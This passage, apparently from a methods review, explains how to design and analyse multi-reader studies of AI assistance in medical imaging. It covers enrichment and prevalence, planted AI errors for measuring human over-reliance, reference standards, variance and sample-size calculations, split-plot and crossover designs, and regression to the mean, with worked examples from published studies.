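Evans and colleagues tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. Each case went to one radiologist. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

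The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed.

The radiologists may have used a laxer cut-off when cancer was common. Evans and colleagues cite consistent laboratory work by Gur and colleagues, in which prevalence affected readers' confidence ratings but not their AUC. But this is probably not the whole explanation. On the usual bell-curve model of ratings, radiologists who only relaxed their cut-off until they missed 12% of cancers would have raised false alarms on about 42% of healthy women, well above the 27% observed. They may also have searched harder in the laboratory, or the clinical figure may be too high, since it is based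 on one reading of each of 50 cancers.

Readers seem to search longer when they expect more disease. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists look for nodules on 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. They told different groups to expect different numbers of abnormal X-rays. The radiologists' AUC did not change significantly, as Health Imaging's *Radiology* reported, but their reading times did. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* gives the average times on healthy X-rays for this study and a second one with a similar design. Radiologists took 8 to 10 seconds when they expected nine abnormal X-rays out of 30, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 22.

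These changes affect both aided and unaided readings, but they don't necessarily cancel out when researchers subtract one from the other. Suppose an AI helps readers catch half of the cancers they would otherwise miss. It would add 15 points to sensitivity in a clinic where readers miss 30%, but only 6 in a laboratory where they miss 12%. If the AI helps most on difficult cases, a stress test full of them will instead exaggerate its benefit to ordinary patients.

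Researchers also have to decide whether to tell readers about the enrichment. The FDA worries that readers will change their behaviour if something alerts them to it. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used 129 malignant and 129 benign cases and told readers that the proportions were about equal, on the grounds that hiding this could distort their cut-offs. Telling them seems better for a set that heavily enriched, because readers would probably notice anyway, and those who noticed only in a later session would bring different expectations to their aided and unaided readings.

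### Reading in a laboratory and in a clinic

Readers in a laboratory also know that their decisions won't affect any patient, and the evidence conflicts on whether they do better or worse as a result. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists reread mammograms they had first read in the clinic. They had done significantly better and differed less from one another in the clinic.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found the opposite tendency among ten expert readers, whose overall accuracy was higher in test sessions than in their clinical reports, possibly because they caught more cancers. The choice of cases could explain some of this difference. Soh and colleagues aimed to give each reader 200 mammograms, including ten cancers the reader had found in the clinic and ten the reader had missed. That selection sets the reader's clinical sensitivity at 50%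 for these cases. Experts normally find well over half of cancers, so their sensitivity would tend to rise on a second reading wherever it took place.

Soh and colleagues also measured agreement between readings in the clinic and in the test sessions, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers had the patient's earlier mammograms and 0.69 when they didn't. Five other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions reached only 0.77. Moving to a laboratory therefore seems to change individual decisions only a little more than ordinary inconsistency does, provided readers have the information they would have at work.

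### Choosing cases by the AI's results

Selecting cases by the AI's earlier results causes similar trouble. In a hypothetical set of 100 cancers, readers find 80 without AI. The AI marks 80 of the 100, including ten that the readers miss, and the readers accept all its marks. They also dismiss five cancers they would have found alone, because the AI did not mark them. Their sensitivity rises from 80% to 85%.

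Suppose the researchers drop the 20 cancers that the AI didn't mark. Of the 80 that remain, readers find 70 without AI and all 80 with it, so sensitivity rises from 87.5% to 100%. The measured gain grows from 5 points to 12.5, and the harm no longer shows because the cases that revealed it were removed. The FDA recommends against enriching a set according to the software's performance. It also wants the cases to be independent of those the developers used to build the software, because the software would probably do unusually well on those.

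Researchers can avoid most of these problems by taking every eligible patient in turn. A 2026 crossover study by Lemke and colleagues, described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, used 1,861 chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience looked for five kinds of abnormality, including nodules and pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). The medical education site Omnicuris describes all five as residents. Each radiologist read the cases five times, once without AI and once with each of four commercial products, with 14 days between sessions.

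None of the products consistently improved accuracy. For effusions and nodules, several radiologist-product pairings were less accurate than the radiologist alone because of extra false positives. Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four were more confident.

The pairings deserve less weight than the overall result. Five radiologists, four products and five abnormalities make 100 comparisons. If the AI had no effect, about five of them would be significant at the usual level by chance without a correction for multiple comparisons. The overall result still contrasts with the gains in many enriched studies. In a set of consecutive patients, most X-rays lack any given abnormality, so the AI has many opportunities to raise a false alarm and few to catch something the radiologist missed.

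The design required 6,000 patient readings from each radiologist, or 30,000 in all, and an abnormality that affects 1% of patients would still appear in only 12 patients. So an enriched set remains the practical choice for a rare disease.

### How many errors the AI makes

An accurate AI makes few errors in a case set of ordinary size, which makes over-reliance hard to measure. If the AI is right on 95 of 100 cases, readers have only five opportunities to follow it when it is wrong. Some of those five errors may be missed diseases and others false alarms, which can affect readers differently. If a reader would have got two of the five cases wrong without the AI, its errors could change her answer from right to wrong in only three.

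Adding readers produces more readings of the same five errors. Some errors are more persuasive than others, and a study with five of them may happen to have an unusually persuasive lot however many people read them. Suppose that wrong advice misleads readers 40% of the time on average, and that this figure varies between errors with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If readers are otherwise alike, the standard error of the estimated over-reliance would be:

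| Readers | Different AI errors | Readings with wrong advice | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 12.7 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 11.3 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 4.0 points |

Recruiting ten times as many readers barely reduces the standard error, whereas including ten times as many AI errors reduces it by more than two thirds with the same total number of misleading readings. But an AI that is right 95% of the time makes 50 errors in about 1,000 cases. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study took nearly three minutes per patient. At that pace, each reader would need about 50 hours for the aided readings alone.

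### Planting errors

Researchers can instead plant errors, deliberately including more than the AI would normally make. They might run the AI on a large archive and pick cases it got wrong, or take a case it got right and show readers a false output.

Fabricated outputs are more flexible than real ones. Researchers can show the same X-ray with correct advice to some readers and wrong advice to others, so the difficulty of the case doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups. (A later section explains how randomly assigned advice can measure reliance.) But fabricated outputs may be unrealistic. A real AI's false alarms often fall on things that look like disease, whereas a fabricated mark on a clear patch of lung is easy to dismiss. A study with many such marks would underestimate over-reliance.

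A third option is to use a weaker AI, which at least produces the errors itself. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers evaluated 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models, using one set-up with high accuracy and another with low accuracy. The drawback is that a weak model may make cruder mistakes than the one a hospital would buy.

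All three methods raise the AI's error rate, and readers may notice. A radiologist who notices several obvious mistakes by the AI in the first hour will probably check it more carefully in the second, and so follow it less than she would a product that was nearly always right.

The extra errors also make the AI look less useful than it is. Researchers can correct for this by calculating its effect separately for cases where it was right and cases where it was wrong, then weighting the two by how often each occurs in practice. In this example, the AI is wrong on 30% of the study's cases but on only 5% of cases in practice:

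| | AI right | AI wrong | In the study (30% wrong) | In practice (5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 78% | 65% | 74.1% | 77.4% |
| Aided accuracy | 85% | 50% | 74.5% | 83.3% |
| Effect of AI | +7 points | −15 points | +0.4 points | +5.9 points |

The AI appears almost useless in the unweighted result. After reweighting, it adds 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 15 = 5.9 points. With the same figures, the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were wrong on about 32% of cases, and its average effect would be harmful only above that rate.

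Reweighting assumes that readers would respond to each piece of advice the same way if errors were rarer. They would probably trust the AI more, in which case both the gain of seven points and the loss of 15 would be larger in practice. Reweighting also assumes that the planted errors resemble real ones. If the planted errors are mostly false alarms and the AI's usual mistake is to miss disease, the researchers should weight the two kinds separately.

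The FDA's advice against selecting cases by the AI's results still applies to the main estimate of accuracy. A study can follow it and still include enough AI errors. The researchers might choose 100 cases without looking at the AI's output, then mix in 25 more that the AI got wrong. They would use the 100 to estimate the change in accuracy, and the AI's errors in all 125 to study over-reliance.

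### False alarms in brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, picked their AI errors from an archive. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on brain scans from 20 patients. They read the scans with and without a commercial AI, in two sessions at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel. In the other ten, it had marked a real aneurysm and made no false marks.

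The readers did not know this. Before the first session, Kim and colleagues showed them five sample cases in which the AI was right, partly to build trust in it. They also told readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images. The table shows how the three groups of three readers responded to the ten scans with false alarms, and their sensitivity and specificity on all 20 scans. Each cell gives the figure without AI first, then the figure with it.

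| Readers | Certain that there was no aneurysm at the false mark | Recommended a follow-up MRI for it | Sensitivity per aneurysm | Specificity per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30, then 7 | 9 of 30, then 21 | 69%, then 100% | 81%, then 66% |
| Radiologists | 18 of 30, then 14 | 7 of 30, then 9 | 97%, then 97% | 70%, then 79% |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 of 30, then 19 | 8 of 30, then 6 | 94%, then 97% | 88%, then 94% |

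Wrong advice clearly influenced the residents, but they also gained the most from correct advice. The harm from wrong advice doesn't show in the average over all nine readers, because specificity was 79% both with and without AI.

Kim and colleagues planned for at least 208 readings and collected 360, counting each as a separate observation. But the residents' over-reliance result comes from three people and ten false alarms, so it is less certain than its p-value of 0.002 suggests. Kim and colleagues selected the scans for false alarms and correct detections rather than for missed aneurysms, so the study is also a poor test of what readers do when the AI misses one.

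The sample cases make it hard to infer how much readers would over-rely on the AI in a hospital. They gave readers the impression that the AI was always right, but half of the scans that followed contained a false alarm. Five scans drawn at random from such a set would all be free of false alarms only about 3% of the time. The sample cases probably increased over-reliance, while the later false alarms may have reduced it.

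### Choosing and preparing the readers

Since experience made such a difference in the aneurysm study, the readers should resemble the people who will use the product. The FDA warns that a few readers with similar training, or from the same clinic, may not represent all its users. A study of software for general radiologists needs general radiologists, even if residents are easier to recruit. If a study includes several levels of experience, the researchers should decide in advance whether to report them separately. Three readers at each level can suggest a difference but are too few to measure it well, because one unusual reader makes up a third of the group.

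More experienced readers may resist bad advice because they know more, but they may also be slower to take good advice. The neuroradiologists found nearly all the aneurysms without AI, so the study had little chance to show whether they were slow to take good advice. Song and colleagues also suggest that expertise may protect readers against persuasive but incorrect explanations from a language model.

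Training should cover how to use the software and the rating scale. The FDA recommends having readers practise rating both normal and abnormal cases. It also says that readers' performance can depend on whether they know which abnormalities the software can mark. A radiologist who doesn't know that a product marks only nodules might take the absence of a mark as evidence against a collapsed lung.

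Practice cases also teach readers how far to trust the AI, even if the researchers don't intend this. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a fair practice set might have one error in 20 cases. Researchers can also state the AI's accuracy, and the obvious figure to use is the one in the product's instructions, because clinicians would have it at work. But if the study includes planted errors, that figure is false for the cases readers are about to see. The researchers could warn readers that the study contains more errors than usual, which would make them more suspicious than in a clinic, or say nothing about accuracy and explain the planted errors afterwards. Saying nothing avoids giving readers a false number. In either case, the researchers should report exactly what they told readers.

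Payment can also affect how readers work. Paying for each reading rewards speed, which could lead readers to accept the AI's answer without much checking. A bonus for correct answers encourages care, but if missed cancers and false alarms reduce it equally, readers may adopt a stricter cut-off for reporting cancer than they would use with patients.

Some incentives are hard to reproduce in a study. Two of Kim and colleagues' readers said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Radiologists don't face that legal risk in a reader study, so this kind of over-reliance might be more common in practice.

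### Who decides the right answer

The reference standard determines when the AI was right and therefore which decisions count as over-reliance. The FDA says the clinicians who set the standard should not also be readers in the study. A radiologist who helped set it would tend to agree with it because it partly reflects her own opinions.

The reference standard's independence from the AI is just as important. Suppose an AI is wrong on ten of 100 cases, and a panel that can see its output accepts four of those mistakes. The AI's measured accuracy is then 94% instead of 90%. On those four cases, a reader who follows the AI's wrong advice is scored as correct, and one who rightly rejects it appears to under-rely on the AI. Even an independent panel can make the same mistakes as the AI if the AI learned from labels that similar experts made from similar images.

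Doctors don't usually biopsy patients who seem healthy, so a study that includes only patients with biopsies leaves out many healthy people. The FDA calls this *verification bias*. Evans and colleagues dealt with it by using biopsies to confirm cancers and at least two years without signs of cancer to confirm healthy breasts.

Lemke and colleagues used the final clinical reports as the reference standard, with CT scans where patients had them. This is practical for 1,200 patients, but such a report is a judgement based largely on the same X-ray. If the AI helped a resident find a nodule that the report had missed, and the patient had no CT scan, the nodule would count as a false positive. Some of the extra false positives with AI could be of this kind.

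#### Knee X-rays scored against two standards

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same decisions against two reference standards. Their participants were Hungarian high-school students without medical training, because the study was about image labelling by non-experts. The students judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, with and without AI, in a crossover with a 28-day washout. In the AI session, they recorded an initial decision before seeing the AI's output.

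The X-rays came from a public collection with existing labels, and the AI was trained on other images from the same collection. Baltay and colleagues chose the 50 images so that the AI's output would differ from the labels on 15 of them, so its accuracy against those labels was 70%. A radiologist and two residents then graded the images without seeing the labels, the AI's output or the students' answers. They judged 23 of the 50 to be indeterminate.

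| Standard and images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Over-reliance, as a share of AI-session answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, all 50 images | 60.4% | 65.3% | 15.6% |
| Panel's grades, 27 clear images | 78.4% | 80.8% | 7.8% |

AI produced a significant gain of nearly five points when performance was measured against the original labels. The gain was about half as large against the panel's grades and was no longer significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178), although a second test found it significant (p = 0.037).

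Most of the reduction came from leaving out the 23 indeterminate images. By the original labels, students gained 7.7 points on those images after seeing the AI's output, but only 2.5 points on the other 27. The AI had mainly helped students match the collection's labels on images that the panel could not classify. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images, the effect of AI almost disappeared if they counted the indeterminate ones as healthy, and was small and not significant if they counted them as diseased.

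Leaving out the indeterminate images reduced over-reliance from 15.6% to 11.4%, and replacing the labels on the remaining 27 images reduced it further to 7.8%. The new labels changed whether the AI's advice counted as correct on only five images. It became correct on three and incorrect on two.

The panel may have been wrong. Its members often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.18 across the five grades of severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also graded the knees as more severe on average than the collection's original labels. The AI agreed with the original label less often on images where the panel disagreed with that label than on the rest, so Baltay and colleagues did not find that the AI shared the collection's mistakes. They did show that a conclusion about AI assistance can depend on which experts supply the answers, as it did when Agarwal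 and colleagues changed their own standard.

A study should settle in advance how the panel will resolve disagreements and how to handle cases it can't classify. Baltay and colleagues' panel resolved disagreements by discussion, and sometimes gave different final grades to images with the same set of initial ratings. Reporting the results three ways, with the unclassified cases left out, counted as healthy, and counted as diseased, shows how much the results depend on how those cases are handled.

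The study also lost 17 of its 68 students, who missed the second session because of illness or scheduling conflicts. Baltay and colleagues analysed only the 51 who finished. Each order began with 34 students, and seven dropped out of the group that started without AI and ten out of the group that started with it. If all 17 would have gained nothing from the AI, the gain for the full group, measured against the original labels, would fall from 4.9 points to 3.7. The ten who started with AI had already answered before and after seeing its output, so an analysis of reliance could have included them.

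## Testing whether accuracy changed

When ten readers each interpret 100 cases with and without AI, they produce 1,000 pairs of readings. Suppose that with AI, 125 of their answers change from wrong to right and 75 change from right to wrong, so accuracy rises by five percentage points. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval around that gain would run from 2.2 to 7.8 points.

But the pairs are not independent. When the AI marks a faint tumour that nine of the ten readers had missed, the researchers count nine corrected answers, although the AI helped with only one case. Another set of 100 X-rays might include three such tumours or none. Similarly, a reader who accepts everything the AI suggests makes many changes that a more sceptical reader would not.

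Suppose differences between cases account for 20% of the variation in gains, and differences between readers for 2%. The variance of the average gain, as a share of the variance of a single pair, is then 0.20/100 + 0.02/10 + 0.78/1,000, or about 0.0048. For 1,000 independent pairs it would be 0.001, so these 1,000 pairs give only about as much precision as 210 independent ones. The interval now runs from about one point worse to 11 points better, so the study hasn't shown that the AI helps. The readers add as much uncertainty as the cases, even though they differ less, because there are only 10 of them.

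### Treating readers and cases as samples

An analysis can treat the readers as *random*, meaning a sample from a wider population, or as *fixed*, meaning the only readers of interest. The same goes for the cases. A hospital considering buying an AI product wants to know how it will work for its own radiologists and future patients, so the analysis should treat both readers and cases as random.

This makes a study larger. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, used an older study in which five radiologists looked for a torn aorta on two kinds of MRI display. They calculated how many cases a similar five-reader study would need for an 80% chance of a significant result (80% power) if the true difference in AUC were 0.05. It would need 213 cases if both readers and cases are treated as random, 166 if only the readers are, and 126 if only the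 cases are. The smaller studies need fewer cases because they support a narrower conclusion. With 126 cases, the researchers could say only that these five radiologists do better with one display than the other.

Hillis and Schartz recommend using at least four readers, and preferably more, to draw a conclusion about readers in general. In the same calculation, a study with three readers could not reach 80% power even with 2,000 cases.

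### The variance of the gain in AUC

The Obuchowski-Rockette method is one of the most common ways to compare AUCs in multi-reader studies. It starts from each reader's AUC with AI and without it. In a *fully crossed* study, where all *r* readers interpret every case under both conditions, the variance of the average gain is:

(2/*r*) × [V_TR + V_e − Cov1 + (*r* − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

| Term | Meaning |
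|---|---|
| V_TR | Half the variance between readers in the AI's true benefit |
| V_e | Chance error in one reader's AUC, from the choice of cases and the reader's own inconsistency |
| Cov1 | Covariance between the errors in one reader's aided and unaided AUCs |
| Cov2 | Covariance between the errors of two readers under the same condition |
| Cov3 | Covariance between the errors of two readers, one aided and one unaided |

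A set of easy cases raises a reader's aided and unaided AUCs together, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the luck, which is why the formula subtracts Cov1. Cov2 − Cov3 represents luck that doesn't cancel. If the set happens to include many cases that suit the AI, every reader gains more than usual, and adding readers won't correct for it.

A study of 100 cases might have V_TR = 0.0004, V_e − Cov1 = 0.0010 and Cov2 − Cov3 = 0.0002. With this V_TR, the true gains of the middle 95% of readers span about 0.11, for example from just under zero to just over 0.10. With eight readers, the variance is (2/8) × (0.0004 + 0.0010 + 7 × 0.0002) = 0.0007, and the standard error is its square root, about 0.026.

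| Readers | Standard error with 100 cases | Standard error with 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| 8 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Unlimited | 0.020 | 0.014 |

With 100 cases, adding readers cannot reduce the standard error below 0.020, the square root of 2 × 0.0002. Doubling the number of cases halves V_e and all three covariances but leaves V_TR unchanged. Eight readers with 200 cases therefore give as small a standard error as an unlimited number of readers with 100 cases.

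*Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, explains the popularity of multi-reader studies by saying that having a second radiologist read 20 cases adds more information than having the first read 20 more. Whether this is true depends on the variances. By the formula, doubling the readers reduces the variance more than doubling the cases only if V_TR is greater than *r* × (Cov2 − Cov3). In the example, this condition would hold only with fewer than two readers. Adding readers would reduce the variance more than adding cases if the AI's benefit varied a lot from reader to reader but little with the choice of cases.

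To test the gain, researchers divide it by its estimated standard error. With two conditions, the estimated variance simplifies to *s*²/*r* + 2(Cov2 − Cov3), where *s*² is the variance of the readers' observed gains. (If the estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 is negative, the method uses zero.) An ordinary paired *t*-test on the readers' AUCs uses only the first term, *s*²/*r*. In the example with eight readers, it would give a standard error of about 0.017 instead of 0.026. The smaller figure is right for conclusions about these 100 cases but not about future patients.

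### How many readers and cases

A study has about 80% power when the true gain is nearly three times the standard error. A study with eight readers and 100 cases could therefore detect a gain in AUC of about 0.075. Detecting a gain of 0.05 would require about 16 readers and 200 cases.

The accuracy of these numbers depends on the variance estimates, which usually come from a pilot or an earlier study. An earlier study has to closely resemble the planned one. *Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs* gives a mammography example that compared reading with and without computer-aided detection, where the correlation between the errors in a reader's two AUCs was 0.95. In the MRI study of the aorta, it was 0.43. As a result, V_e − Cov1 is 5% of V_e in the mammography example and 57% in the MRI study. A researcher who planned a study of AI assistance using the MRI figure might recruit far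 more readers than necessary, while using the mammography figure for a study with a much lower correlation would make that study too small.

Good estimates are hard to find because papers seldom publish them. Singh and colleagues found that none of the lung-nodule studies in their review reported the paired data or the within-reader correlations, so they expect their pooled intervals to be too narrow.

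Some studies choose their sample size for a goal other than measuring a change in accuracy. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* based its sample size of 500 cases on the expected width of the interval around a single reader's AUC. That width indicates little about how precisely 17 readers can measure an average gain, which also depends on how correlated their errors are.

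### Split-plot designs

Reading 200 cases twice is a lot to ask of a radiologist. In a *split-plot* design, researchers divide the readers and the cases into blocks, and each reader interprets only the cases in her own block, with and without AI. The variance of the overall gain is then the variance within a block divided by the number of blocks. With the figures from the earlier example:

| Design | Readers | Cases | Readings per reader | Total readings | Standard error |
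|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 8 | 100 | 200 | 1,600 | 0.026 |
| Two blocks | 8 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 0.030 |
| Fully crossed | 8 | 50 | 100 | 800 | 0.036 |
| Two blocks | 16 | 100 | 100 | 1,600 | 0.025 |

Splitting eight readers into two blocks, each reading half of the 100 cases, halves the number of readings and raises the standard error only from 0.026 to 0.030. Dropping 50 cases would also halve the readings but raise the standard error to 0.036. The split-plot design has the smaller standard error because it keeps all 100 cases, and readings of different cases are less correlated than readings of the same case.

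*Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs* supports the same conclusion. With six readers and 720 readings in total, a two-block design using 120 patients had an efficiency of 1.0, compared with 0.83 for a fully crossed design using 60 patients. Fully crossing all 120 patients raised efficiency to 1.16 but doubled the number of readings.

A split-plot design makes sense when cases with a reliable diagnosis are plentiful and readers' time is scarce. If establishing each diagnosis requires an expensive panel of experts, having every reader interpret every case is better. Researchers should assign readers and cases to blocks at random and include both diseased and healthy patients in every block, since they can't calculate an AUC without both.

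Using the MRI figures, Hillis and Schartz calculate that a parallel-group study would need ten readers in each of two groups, with 135 cases, to match the power of eight readers who interpret 134 cases under both conditions.

### Software and regression models

Hillis and Schartz's free program calculates sample sizes for fully crossed, split-plot and parallel-group designs. Common choices for the analysis are OR-DBM MRMC, the R package RJafroc, and iMRMC, which uses a method by Gallas and colleagues that compares pairs of diseased and healthy cases.

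The choice of analysis method usually matters little. For the mammography example, *Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs* reports three analyses of the same 0.0076 gain in AUC. Their standard errors ranged from 0.0040 to 0.0043 and their p-values from 0.064 to 0.079. In simulations, the three methods had almost identical power.

For yes/no outcomes such as sensitivity, researchers often use a regression instead. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used both, with the Obuchowski-Rockette method for AUC and generalised linear mixed models for sensitivity and specificity. In such a mixed model, the log-odds of a correct answer depend on whether the reader had AI, the session, and random terms for the reader and the case.

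A random term for each reader allows for differences in skill, but not for differences in how much the AI helps. Unless another term lets the AI's effect vary between readers, the model in effect sets V_TR to zero, and the interval will usually be too narrow. The same applies to cases. A model with all these terms may fail to fit when there are only five or six readers. Researchers should then report the failure and use a simpler method that still accounts for variation among both readers and cases, rather than drop terms until the model fits.

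Another option is *generalised estimating equations*, which estimate an average effect and adjust its standard error for correlation within clusters. The usual software allows only one kind of cluster. Clustering by reader ignores the correlation between readings of the same case, and clustering by case ignores the correlation between readings by the same reader. The adjustment also tends to be too small when there are few clusters, such as eight readers.

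### Testing for period effects and carry-over

In a crossover study, the analysis should also check whether the AI's effect was the same in both sessions. Suppose half the readers use AI first and the other half work alone first. Readers are right 70% of the time without AI and 76% with it, and practice adds two percentage points in the second session. Those who used AI first also remember some of its advice, which adds another three points when they later work alone.

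| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 76% | 75% |
| Unaided first | 70% | 78% |

The AI's effect is 6 points in the first session (76 − 70) and 3 points in the second (78 − 75). The 3-point difference between them is the carry-over, which appears in a regression as an interaction between condition and period. The full crossover estimate is the average of the two effects, 4.5 points.

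Researchers estimate the period effect by averaging the two groups' changes between sessions. Here the average is (−1 + 8)/2 = 3.5 points, which is the two points from practice plus half of the carry-over.

#### The lung pathology trial

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, report a crossover study that included both checks. Eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou diagnosed 658 cases with and without an AI's predicted diagnosis on the screen. The tasks included telling two types of lung cancer apart and deciding whether a tumour had spread from another organ. Researchers randomly chose which pathologists used the AI first and left four weeks between the periods. Each group had two senior and two junior pathologists.

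Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. The table shows the results as odds ratios, where 2 would mean that AI doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis.

| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Both periods | Odds ratio 2.31 (95% interval 2.13 to 2.51) |
| First period only | Odds ratio 2.48 (2.19 to 2.81) |
| Interaction between AI and period | p = 0.18 |

The first-period result is the more useful of the two checks because no pathologist had yet seen any of the trial's cases, so memory can't explain the gain. If the full estimate is roughly the average of the two periods on a logarithmic scale, the odds ratio in the second period was about 2.15. A smaller effect in the second period could be due to chance. It could also arise if pathologists remembered the AI's advice or repeated their own answers, both of which would make the AI look less helpful than it is.

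The intervals are too narrow, however. The main model treated each pathologist's two readings of a case as a cluster, which gives 5,264 clusters, and assumed that different clusters were independent. This gives the gain of 8.5 percentage points a standard error of about 0.4 points. But junior pathologists gained 12.5 points and senior ones 4.4. Even if all four pathologists at each level had gained the same amount, treating the eight as a random sample would give a standard error of about 1.5 points and an interval of roughly 5 to 12 points. The AI still clearly helped, and all eight pathologists improved, but the size of the benefit is less certain than the published interval implies.

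The first-period analysis clustered readings by pathologist, but its interval is still too narrow. If accuracy in that period was close to the overall figures, treating every reading as independent would give an interval from about 2.1 to 2.9. The published interval is narrower, even though the analysis compares only four pathologists with four others. One likely reason is that all eight read the same cases, so the calculation leaves out the chance variation in which cases were in the set. Having only eight clusters probably narrowed the interval further.

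#### Why a non-significant interaction is weak reassurance

A p-value of 0.18 doesn't show that there was no carry-over. The interaction test compares two groups of readers, so any difference in their skill affects the result. In the worked example, suppose the readers who used AI first happened to be 1.5 points less accurate than the others. They would score 74.5% and 73.5%. The AI's effect would be 4.5 points in both sessions, and the interaction would be zero despite the three points of carry-over.

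Small groups make such differences likely. If readers' average accuracy has a standard deviation of four points, a crossover with four readers in each group has a margin of error of about 14 points on the interaction, which is larger than the whole effect of the AI in the lung trial. Balancing the groups by experience, as Guo and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Researchers can get a much stronger test by having each reader assess some cases with AI and others without it in every session, so that each reader's skill affects both sides of the comparison. For each reader, they should separately randomise which cases come with AI first. Otherwise, a difference in difficulty between the sets of cases could bias the comparison, as a difference in skill between readers could.

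It is also a mistake to choose which result to report based on the interaction test. Some researchers use the full crossover if the interaction is not significant and only the first period if it is. But the interaction may be significant just because one group happened to be more skilled, and the same difference would then bias the first-period comparison. It is better to choose the main analysis in advance and report the first-period estimate alongside it, whatever the result of the interaction test.

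### Do weaker readers gain most?

Many studies report that AI helps weaker readers most. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* reports the largest gains among less experienced clinicians. The average AUC of three such readers rose from 0.735 to 0.818 with AI. This pattern seems plausible, because a reader who makes more mistakes leaves more for the AI to correct.

But researchers can find this pattern when it doesn't exist. Suppose every reader has a true accuracy of 70% without AI and 75% with it. Each reads 50 cases under each condition, and the scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the researchers divide the readers in half by their unaided scores, the bottom half will average about 65% and the top half about 75%. With AI, both halves will average about 75%. The bottom half will appear to gain ten points and the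 top half nothing, although the AI raised every reader's true accuracy by five points.

This is *regression to the mean*. The bottom half contains the readers who were unlucky in the unaided session, and bad luck doesn't usually repeat. The mistake comes from using the same unaided score twice, first to decide who is weak and then to calculate the gain. Grouping readers by years of experience avoids it, since luck in the study can't affect how long someone has worked. The larger gain among junior pathologists in the lung trial is therefore not regression to the mean.

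The trial's analysis of difficult cases is more doubtful. Guo and colleagues had no independent ratings of difficulty, so they defined a case as difficult if many of the eight pathologists got it wrong without AI. They found that AI helped most on these cases. But several pathologists probably misread some of them by chance, and would have done better on a second reading even without AI. Guo and colleagues describe this measure of difficulty as exploratory.

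#### Separate cases for skill and benefit

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring a reader's unaided skill on one set of cases and her gain from AI on another. In the example with equal readers, those who scored badly on the first set would have average luck on the second, so both halves would gain about five points.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) used this method on data from 140 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment of Agarwal and colleagues. It measured error the same way Agarwal and colleagues did, but on a scale from 0 to 100.

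When unaided error and improvement were measured on the same cases, radiologists with larger unaided errors seemed to benefit much more. Each extra point of unaided error went with 0.31 points more improvement, or 0.36 after a correction for measurement error, and the relationship was highly significant. With separate cases, it was no longer significant. The relationship was significant for three of the 15 individual abnormalities, but for none of them after a correction for multiple comparisons.

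Using separate cases creates a smaller problem, which the correction for measurement error addresses. A score based on only some of the cases is a noisy measure of skill, and noise in a predictor pulls the estimated slope towards zero. Without the correction, a study could miss a real relationship between skill and benefit.

Yu and colleagues conclude that unaided performance poorly predicts who benefits from AI. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools didn't predict it either. However, their estimates are consistent with a modest relationship, particularly among the weakest radiologists. In the group with the largest unaided errors, the estimated effect of AI ranged from about two points worse to one point better. The AI also had little average effect in this experiment, so the results may not apply to a product that helps most readers.

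Yu and colleagues also compared the radiologists who gained more than the median with those who gained less, and found a highly significant difference. That p-value is not informative, because sorting people by their gains guarantees that the top half gained more. The size of the difference is more useful. After they shrank the individual estimates to allow for chance, the two halves were still 0.83 points apart, so radiologists probably differ in how much AI helps them. However, researchers can't use these measurements to predict which radiologists will benefit.

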